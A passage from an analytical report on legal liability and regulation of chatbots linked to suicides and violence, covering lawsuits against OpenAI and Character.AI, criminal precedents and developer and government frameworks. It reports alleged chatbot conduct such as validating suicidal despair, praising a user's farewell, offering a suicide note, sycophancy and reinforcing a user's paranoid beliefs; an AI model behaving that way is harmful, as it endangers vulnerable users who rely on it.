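Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so they can miss harm that is visible in a population. In the earlier example, a chatbot raises the number of deaths after conversations about suicide from 150 to 165 a week. The chance that it caused any particular death is 15 in 165, or about 9%, so on those figures alone all 165 families would lose. The chatbot would have to more than double the risk before statistics were enough to win a case, which is why the lawyers rely on chat logs that might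 show which deaths it caused.

A court could also find a company liable for a chatbot whose marginal harm is negative. If the chatbot prevented fifty deaths and caused one, the family of the person who died could still win. A verdict for or against OpenAI would therefore not establish whether ChatGPT is safe or whether it does more harm than good.

#### Suicide as an intervening act

A defendant may not be liable even if the death would not have happened without their wrong. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation between the wrong and the death. Most American states now recognise exceptions, such as when a hospital or prison had a duty to protect the person, or when the wrong caused an impulse the person could not control.

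A California appeals court set out the state's approach in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow blamed her husband's suicide on the defendants' threats. Defendants can be liable for a suicide if they intended to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the death. If they were only negligent, they are not liable when the person understood what he was doing and had the power to stop. This rule could seriously hinder families who allege negligence, because OpenAI can argue that the user still had control.

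OpenAI might also benefit from *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who had received counselling from his pastors sued the church after his suicide. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot is not a licensed therapist either. But *Nally* concerned a failure to prevent a suicide, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made their son's suicide more likely.

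### Words that carried no instructions

In some other suits, the information the chatbot gave hardly matters. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Fortune (2025), she alleged that a Character.AI bot told him to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it never directed him to a helpline. The words "come home" contain no dangerous information, so any influence they had on him must have come from the relationship that preceded them.

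In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She had to assume that the allegations were true, so she did not rule on whether they were. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered what caused Sewell's death.

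Judge Conway's distinction helps families whose complaint is about the relationship a chatbot formed with a user. A company chooses to build a chatbot that remembers confidences or imitates affection. No library offers an equivalent, so these choices are hard to defend by saying that the information was available anyway. But flattery reaches users as words, and a court may find it difficult to condemn the design that produces it without also judging what the words express.

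Lawyers filed seven more suits in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that all seven suits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One suit concerns Zane Shamblin, who allegedly told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes a reply in which the chatbot said goodbye and praised him. If the quotation is accurate and complete, the reply contained no practical information.

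#### Mathias Habib and the philosophy lessons

The Habib case is an unusual test of the availability argument because the alleged harm came from ideas that have been available in writing for about two thousand years. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his family sued OpenAI in October. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the allegations. After Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas he had not asked about. When he later asked whether he should kill himself, it allegedly wrote admiringly about how ancient philosophers had died, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

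Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the family, says that the conversations convinced Mathias that life was suffering and death was freedom. It also says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier risk, as it did in the Raine case. But teenagers often hide distress, so he may have been unwell without anyone knowing.

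Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). The count proves little, since any long discussion of ancient ethics would use those words often. The tone of ChatGPT's replies matters more, as does what it wrote once Mathias mentioned suicide.

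A defender of the availability argument can fairly point out that millions of students read the Stoics without coming to harm. The family's best answer is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can adapt what comes next to a particular boy. A teacher who noticed that a pupil was becoming fascinated by the deaths of philosophers could change the subject or call his parents. If ChatGPT instead kept selecting the bleakest ideas, the harm lay in that selection, which Mathias would not have found by reading Marcus Aurelius.

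Courts have been wary of holding speech responsible for suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued, alleging that an Ozzy Osbourne song had encouraged their 19-year-old son to kill himself. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim. The song was a recording that played the same words to everyone, so the court did not have to consider speech that responds to what a listener says, as a chatbot's does.

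### When the victim is someone else

Cases about violence against others also involve a crime by someone other than the defendant. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as an independent cause of the harm, but may hold the defendant responsible if the crime was foreseeable. American courts also commonly hold people liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to someone they know is committing a wrong. They treat encouragement like practical help, and require knowledge of the wrong for both.

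That requirement is central to the suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in one suit, OpenAI defends ChatGPT's answers as factual and public, and also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The plaintiff in that suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, which OpenAI denies.

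The argument that the information was available anyway answers only the claim that the chatbot supplied facts, whereas OpenAI's lack of knowledge is also a defence to the alleged encouragement. If the logs contain only neutral answers to scattered questions, the availability argument is strong and the company should probably win on causation. If the logs show the chatbot approving a plan, the plaintiffs still have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew or ought to have known, because the chatbot's approval does not automatically count as the company's knowledge.

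In another case, in August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs about her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg lived with his mother, so he needed no information from a chatbot to find her. If ChatGPT contributed, it did so by giving him a reason to act rather than an opportunity, a distinction Hart and Honoré drew.

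Soelberg's own estate has also sued, in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to pause that case while the state case proceeded. Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026. Daily Journal (2026) explains that the state case concerns the killing and the federal case concerns the suicide, so resolving the state case might not resolve the federal one. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had influenced Soelberg.

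A San Francisco judge has also acted on a threat of future violence. A woman sued in April 2026, saying her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan attacks on her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended and give her lawyers his chat logs. The order did not depend on whether he could find similar help from another chatbot, although a determined stalker presumably could.

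### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Most of the California suits are now part of a single proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge manages the suits together, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases in *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, and paused them until a permanent judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it.

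By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could be 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now presides, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 1 December The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33. None of these orders decides whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

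The main legal dispute is over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective design even if it took reasonable care. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, calls this question important because product law also covers missing warnings and sometimes allows punitive damages. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to rely on claims such as negligence. The families must prove causation in either case.

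OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. The defence fits better when a chatbot repeats a fact from a website, because it is passing on something another person wrote. It is harder to apply to a message telling one boy that his brother does not really know him, because no other person wrote that message.

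State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Courts in nine states will therefore consider similar claims at the same time. The eight newer cases were only seven weeks old at the start of December.

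The states' examples of harm include promoting or assisting suicide and violence, failing to discourage them, and encouraging delusions. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and encouraged dependency. But a state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that the product killed a particular person. A company that advertises an untested ladder as tested has misled its customers even if nobody falls. The availability argument is almost irrelevant to such a claim, because other dangerous sources would not make OpenAI's statements about the safety of its product true.

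The lawsuits could still improve the evidence on marginal harm, because courts can order companies to hand over internal tests and records that researchers have been unable to obtain. If OpenAI compared different versions of its replies before release, those comparisons would be more informative than any single conversation, but a settlement could keep them secret.

### Encouraging, assisting and informing

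Criminal courts have been deciding for years how far one person is responsible for another's suicide. These cases do not apply directly to chatbots, because they concern people, who can have intentions. But they show that legal systems disagree about which channel of influence should be punished.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, Massachusetts prosecuted Michelle Carter over the 2014 death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. She was 17 and he was 18. He had already worked out how to end his life, and she had sent him many messages urging him to do it. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. Carter told him by telephone to go back, and did not call for help.

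The trial judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. He relied on her instruction to Roy to go back after he had stopped his suicide attempt, and on her failure to summon help afterwards. He did not rely on her earlier messages, because Roy had broken the causal link between them and his death by stopping. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, holding that free speech did not protect reckless pressure that overcame a vulnerable person's will to live.

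Roy knew the same things when he stopped as when he resumed, and the call came in between, so the case comes close to separating the effect of the call from the effect of information. But the evidence about the call is weaker than the conviction suggests. Nobody recorded it, and the court relied heavily on a message in which Carter later told a friend what she had said.

The Minnesota Supreme Court drew a different line in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman. He befriended people in despair, made false suicide pacts with them and gave them practical advice. Two of them died, a man in England and a student in Canada. A judge convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide.

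The Supreme Court struck out the words "advises" and "encourages" as violations of the First Amendment. It accepted that the state has a compelling interest in preserving life, but thought the ban covered too much speech, including general discussion of suicide and support for someone's decision. It kept the ban on assisting, and held that words alone can assist if they give a person what they need to carry out the act. The lower court then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide and attempting to assist the student's. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the conviction involving the man and overturned the one involving the student, who had not followed Melchert-Dinkel's instructions.

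English law treats encouraging suicide and assisting it alike. The Suicide Act 1961, which Parliament amended in 2009, makes it a crime in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide with the intention of doing so. This is a crime even if nobody dies or attempts suicide.

| | Encouragement | Practical assistance | Must someone die? |
|---|---|---|---|
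| Massachusetts, after *Carter* | Manslaughter if reckless pressure overcomes the person's will | Manslaughter if reckless conduct causes the death | Yes |
| Minnesota, after *Melchert-Dinkel* | Protected speech | A crime if intentional | No, since assisting an attempt is a lesser crime |
| England and Wales | A crime if intentional | A crime if intentional | No |

The availability argument is weak in England, because a prosecutor need not show that the defendant's words made any difference. It is stronger in Massachusetts, where the prosecution must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death. In Minnesota, a defendant might argue that he did not give another person "what he needed" if that person already had it.

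Minnesota's rule is nearly the opposite of what the marginal-harm analysis might suggest. In the earlier worked example, encouragement accounted for 1.9 of the 2.1 added harms per 1,000 people, but a law like Minnesota's would punish the instructions that accounted for the other 0.2. Melchert-Dinkel's pretended friendship and false pacts would probably have been harder for his victims to find elsewhere than his instructions, yet he remained convicted because of the instructions.

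The court's reason was the breadth of the word "encouraging", not which kind of speech does more damage. The word could cover a woman who tells her dying brother that she understands his decision, or a writer who defends assisted dying to a reader who is ill. Instructions are easier to identify, and a ban on them leaves people free to express any view about suicide. A legislature that criminalises speech has to consider everyone the law might silence, and the formula for M doesn't count them.

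*Carter* suggests that a narrower rule is possible. Pressuring one vulnerable person while he is trying to stop is very different from giving an opinion about assisted dying. A law limited to that kind of pressure would cover some of the most harmful encouragement without applying to the woman or the writer. But it would miss the slower encouragement that the Raine and Habib families allege, in which no single message amounts to a command.

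Publishing information can create liability even when it is already on public sale. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The book's public availability did not protect the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of argument that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer would not concede that, and ordinary answers to factual questions are far easier to defend.

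These crimes are hard to apply to a chatbot mainly because they require intent. A chatbot is not a legal person, and OpenAI presumably never intended any user to die. The California plaintiffs nevertheless cite the state's crime of deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide in their civil claims. California courts have read that law narrowly, requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to the death, so the plaintiffs may do better with claims about defective design.

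Free speech protections may also limit those claims, because a court that awards damages for words is using state power. But the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide without waiting for a statute or a verdict, and without silencing the woman, the writer or anyone else.

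## How developers and regulators assess these harms

Developers and regulators try to assess these harms before anyone sues, using research methods, companies' own rules for their models and, increasingly, legislation. Many of the frameworks were originally designed for a different danger, that someone would use AI to hurt other people, so they are better suited to assessing the sharing of facts than encouragement or relationships.

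### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating how much danger an open model adds. An open model is one whose trained parameters are widely available to download. Its developer cannot withdraw it after release and usually cannot see what people do with it. The method borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

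1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

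The availability argument belongs to the fourth step. If a model only repeats biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. The two studies tested models far weaker than today's, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved.

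Under this method, a model can still add risk when the harm was already possible. One of the two worked examples is sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk, because someone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no technical skill. In the other example, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of early-2024 models to be low because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use AI too.

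They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed every step. They said this did not make those studies wrong, but the studies were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk. People who use the availability argument sometimes treat a lack of evidence of marginal harm as evidence that there is none.

The usual baseline is the world as it is, but Kapoor and colleagues also let assessors use hypothetical ones, such as a world where the company offers the same model only through a service it controls. They wanted assessors to check whether the safeguards on closed models work instead of assuming that they do.

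### Applying the steps to a companion chatbot

Suppose a companion app remembers its users' troubles and tends to agree when they say that life will never get better. Kapoor and colleagues limited their method to intentional misuse, so it does not cover this app, which nobody is misusing. The next table shows their example of altered images beside a version adapted for the companion app.

| Step | Altered sexual images | A companion that validates despair |
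|---|---|---|
| Threat | People making images of acquaintances or public figures | A lonely user confides every night, and the app agrees that nothing will change |
| Existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping tools | Self-harm and isolation among similar people without the app |
| Existing defences | Platforms that remove the images | Friends, relatives, doctors and crisis lines |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Real incidents, and tools that need little skill | Chat logs, and trials that compare different kinds of reply |
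| Ease of defence | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, because the company can change the replies for everyone |
| Uncertainty | Whether misuse will move to smaller platforms | Rare severe harm, and what users would have done otherwise |

The description of the threat needs the most rewriting. A security analyst starts with an attacker's aims and resources. A companion app's user has no hostile aim, so the assessor has to describe a sequence of events instead: what the user says, how the app replies, and how the user's behaviour may change over several weeks. Describing one bad reply is not enough if the harm depends on repetition.

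Assessors also need to estimate users' existing risk carefully. People who download a companion app may already be lonelier than average. If so, the general population's rate of self-harm is too low a baseline, and using it would attribute to the app some harm that would have happened anyway.

The original method treats defences as separate from the model. A spam filter, for example, still works when a scam email is written by AI. But a companion app can weaken the user's defences, either by taking up the evenings she used to spend with friends or by telling her that they don't understand her. Suppose 200 of 1,000 despairing users would tell a friend this month, and one in 20 of those conversations would prevent an episode of self-harm. Friends would then prevent ten episodes. If the app halves the number of users who tell a friend, there will be five more episodes, even if its own replies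 do no harm. An assessor who listed "friends and family" as an existing defence without checking whether the app weakens it would miss those five episodes.

The evidence for the fourth step is incomplete. The trials and chat logs described earlier give reasons for concern, but no trial tested hopeless replies on people at risk of suicide. An accurate assessment would therefore describe the harm as plausible but of unknown size.

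Defending against these harms is easier than with open models, because the company runs the app and can change it within days. But a user who misses the old version may leave for another app that could be worse, even though, unlike an attacker, she isn't trying to evade a safeguard. A sudden change in the app's personality may also distress people who have become attached to it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. This gap is bigger for companions. The people who enjoy an image generator are usually not the people who appear in fake images, but a companion may bring the same user relief on most evenings and confirm her hopelessness on the worst one. An assessor would need to estimate both effects for the same group of people.

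### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that the constitution's content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour but that Claude may not always live up to it. On its website, Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

The constitution includes the idea of marginal harm without making it decisive. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider the "counterfactual impact" of its actions, and Anthropic gives requests for freely available information as an example. Claude should also consider seven other factors:

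- how likely the harm is
- how severe and reversible it is
- how many people it affects
- whether Claude would be its proximate (direct) cause
- whether the person consented
- how far Claude would be responsible
- how vulnerable the people involved are

The list has no weights, so nobody can calculate an answer from it, but it shows why availability alone can't determine how Claude should respond to a suicidal person. The facts may be easy to find online, but the user is vulnerable and death is irreversible. "Counterfactual impact" is also broader than availability, because Claude's encouragement has a large counterfactual impact on someone who would otherwise have heard none.

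Consent is harder to apply. Anthropic mentions it for information that could harm only the user who asks for it, and wants Claude to respect people's right to take legal but very dangerous risks. Deferring to consent makes sense for a climber planning a difficult route, but much less for someone whose wish to die may pass by morning. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves it to resolve such conflicts by judgement, which Anthropic concedes is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

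Anthropic also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely causes with Claude's help. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked. That standard would apply to an unrequested offer to write a suicide note, which the Raine family alleges ChatGPT made, but not to an answer to a question about a medicine.

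#### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic describes Claude's replies as more like policies than individual choices, because so many people use Claude. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage or the rest would benefit greatly.

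This exercise works well for facts, and its result is even clearer for encouragement. Suppose 1,000 people write that their families would be better off without them. Many have just had an argument, some want reassurance, and perhaps 50 are thinking about suicide. A reply that agrees with them endangers the 50 and does not help the other 950. By contrast, if 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, most of them benefit from the answer.

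Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send a particular "context", which can include the earlier conversation. This exercise is harder to use for a long relationship because no two people have the same three months of messages. An assessor could instead group users by a few relevant features, such as talking to Claude every night and repeatedly expressing hopelessness, and ask which replies would be best for each group.

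Anthropic addresses the availability argument most directly in its example of a user who asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home. It says that even if the user could get the instructions elsewhere, supplying them without hesitation would not be in line with Claude's character. This reason does not depend on consequences, so it resembles what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle and is open to the same doubt, that a refusal may leave others worse off. Anthropic partly answers this by saying that Claude should never treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

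The constitution also has Claude weigh harm to Anthropic, such as damage to its reputation because Claude, rather than another AI, did something. This harm remains even if every competitor would have done the same, so the company has a selfish reason to reject the circular baseline. But concern for reputation protects users only from harms that other people find out about.

#### Manipulation and reliance

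Anthropic's constitution has separate rules on how Claude may influence people. Under these rules, Claude should use only legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception when Claude uses them to create a false impression, which covers the paltering that Costello and colleagues studied. Such deception would break the rules even if every claim were already publicly available.

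Companies that build products on Claude may not tell it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Several of the goodbye messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would probably break this rule.

On relationships, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the user having other good sources of support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. These aims are sensible but hard to measure. Someone who has withdrawn from her friends may sincerely say she prefers the chatbot, and users in Anthropic's research gave unusually high ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

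The conversations in that research took place before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the study with newer models would show whether the problem has become less common, although Anthropic has changed much else about its models since then.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the principles of action in OpenAI's *Model Spec* with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override a rule at the highest level, "root".

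The 2025 version has separate root rules for dangerous information and for encouragement. The rule on information hazards covers detailed, usable instructions for causing serious harm, and the model may still discuss such subjects in general terms. Another rule forbids the model from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. That rule depends on the user's state, so it can apply to harmless facts.

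In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day. The model should gently suggest that the user rest and talk to a professional or a loved one. Praising the user's energy and listing the flights breaks the rule, although anyone can look up flight prices. In another example, a user thinks that newsreaders can read his thoughts. The model should acknowledge how he feels without agreeing with the belief.

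Another root rule bars the model from forming any kind of relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human contact. OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply telling a user that the model sees him "like they never could". This resembles what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine about his brother. Raine died six months before OpenAI published this version.

OpenAI says its separate principles for users under 18 call for extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". A chatbot that agrees to keep such a secret gives the teenager no new information, but it may help hide the behavior from a parent who would have stepped in.

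#### The October 2026 version

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the new rulebook are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where they are needed to protect people. The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz found that the red lines were unchanged and the order of authority was fundamentally the same. Those red lines include a commitment not to allow OpenAI's models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

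One new passage on encouragement gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually want as a decision she has made. This guidance would have helped the Claude users who regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them. It also keeps the model from overruling an adult who has thought the matter through.

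The new version also has sections on using context, such as past chats and memories. Memory makes tailored framing easier, but a chatbot also needs it to notice that someone has sounded hopeless for three weeks. Mowshowitz argued that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Slow encouragement over many conversations is one such case, and a short example can hardly illustrate it.

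A company's rules are evidence only of how it wants its models to behave. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its rules. OpenAI does test some of this behaviour, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. These cover routes to harm that a test for dangerous facts would miss. However, they score only the model's replies, so they cannot show whether users became less dependent or came to less harm.

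### Persuasion in frontier safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish frameworks for the most serious dangers from their most capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as one of its four main risk categories in December 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

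Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets several criteria. One is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not have produced the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This is a form of the availability argument, but it has a better baseline than most because the date is fixed, so OpenAI can't treat a new model as harmless just because last year's model was equally dangerous. Including scale and cost also helps, because a tireless source of encouragement to self-harm that talks to millions of people is new, even though such encouragement is very old.

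The severity criterion is a greater obstacle to including companionship or encouragement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The chatbot in the earlier example, which causes 15 extra deaths a week, would take about two and a half years to cause 2,000, and those deaths would be scattered among many others it did not cause. A framework designed for sudden catastrophes is the wrong one for assessing this kind of harm, so removing persuasion from it is defensible if OpenAI measures the harm properly elsewhere.

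The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

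These conditions make the clause better than simply pointing to a rival, but the baseline is still circular. Even with the promise to remain more protective, the least careful company sets the minimum standard. The clause is easier to defend for dangerous knowledge, which nobody can take back after an open release, than it would be for encouragement, because a rival's cruel chatbot doesn't make cruelty from ChatGPT any safer for its users.

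By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Because the harm must be additional, this is a test of marginal harm, and the definition includes influence over the course of a conversation. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measure this kind of ability to change beliefs and behaviour. But a companion that validates despair because agreement pleases its users has no malicious operator, so it fits the definition poorly. Google DeepMind also says that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

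The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The definition mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and when people can't reasonably detect the influence. The Code therefore describes tailored framing better than the other two frameworks.

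The code's definition covers targeting large populations or important decision-makers, so it could exclude a chatbot that unintentionally harms isolated users one at a time. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, and they may include distress caused by chatbots among these. The code lets a company skip independent outside testing of a risk if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, so a competitor's closed model will seldom qualify.

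### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

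This test compares the user's decision with the one he would have made without the manipulation. A company could not defend itself just by showing that he might have read the same facts elsewhere. It would have to argue that his decision would have been the same, which is much closer to the question that matters for marginal harm.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot that agrees with a user who feels hopeless. The developer may not have designed the agreement as a manipulative technique, since it can result from training a model on replies that users liked. A regulator would have a stronger case against a companion chatbot that pretends to suffer when the user says goodbye.

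Another part of Article 5 may fit better, because it does not require a manipulative technique. It prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation in a way that distorts the person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The age criterion covers a 15-year-old, and someone with long-term depression may count as disabled. An adult whose wife died last month may be just as vulnerable without belonging to any of these groups. A regulator would also have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, not just that it failed to detect it.

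### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

Two American states regulate the relationship between users and AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Neither law depends on whether a user could have found the same information elsewhere.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | A system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | A system that gives human-like replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship |
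| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service | A public protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to a crisis service |
| Reminders that it is not human | At the start and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person might be misled, and every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break |
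| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by people who suffer an injury, for at least $1,000 per violation |

The definitions matter because many people use general-purpose chatbots as companions. ChatGPT can hold personal conversations and remember earlier ones, so it arguably meets California's definition, which excludes products such as customer-service bots. New York's definition is narrower because it requires all three features. It might not cover a chatbot that never asks an unprompted emotional question, even if users form an equally strong bond with it.

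California's protocol comes closest to regulating encouragement, since a message that praises a user's plan to die is plainly suicide content. But its wording is so broad that a cautious company might end every conversation that mentions suicide, which carries the risk of abandonment that Saltz and Leibowicz describe. A better protocol would forbid chatbots from encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it, but still let them talk with users about it.

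New York's law covers detection and referral but little else in the conversation, so a chatbot could comply and still encourage a user's despair.

The reminders probably do less than legislators hoped. According to OpenAI's figures, few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so most would never see the later reminders. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would not see them either. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery also suggest that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not remove its influence.

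An early draft of the California law went further on relational harm and would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, so the final law does little about an adult's growing dependence on a companion unless self-harm comes up.

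From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. If a company reports 50,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, or it may have more users or be better at detecting crises. The state could learn far more by also asking for the number of users, the detector's error rates and the results of any safety changes the company introduced for some users before others.

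### What each framework would miss

The next table compares the frameworks. "None" in the baseline column means the rule applies regardless of what the user could have found elsewhere.

| Framework | Baseline | Channels it covers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' six steps | Existing technology, closed models or another stated alternative | Mainly facts and technical ability | Harm to a user whom nobody is trying to hurt |
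| Claude's constitution | Freely available information, as one factor among several | All four | Slow harm from replies that each look acceptable |
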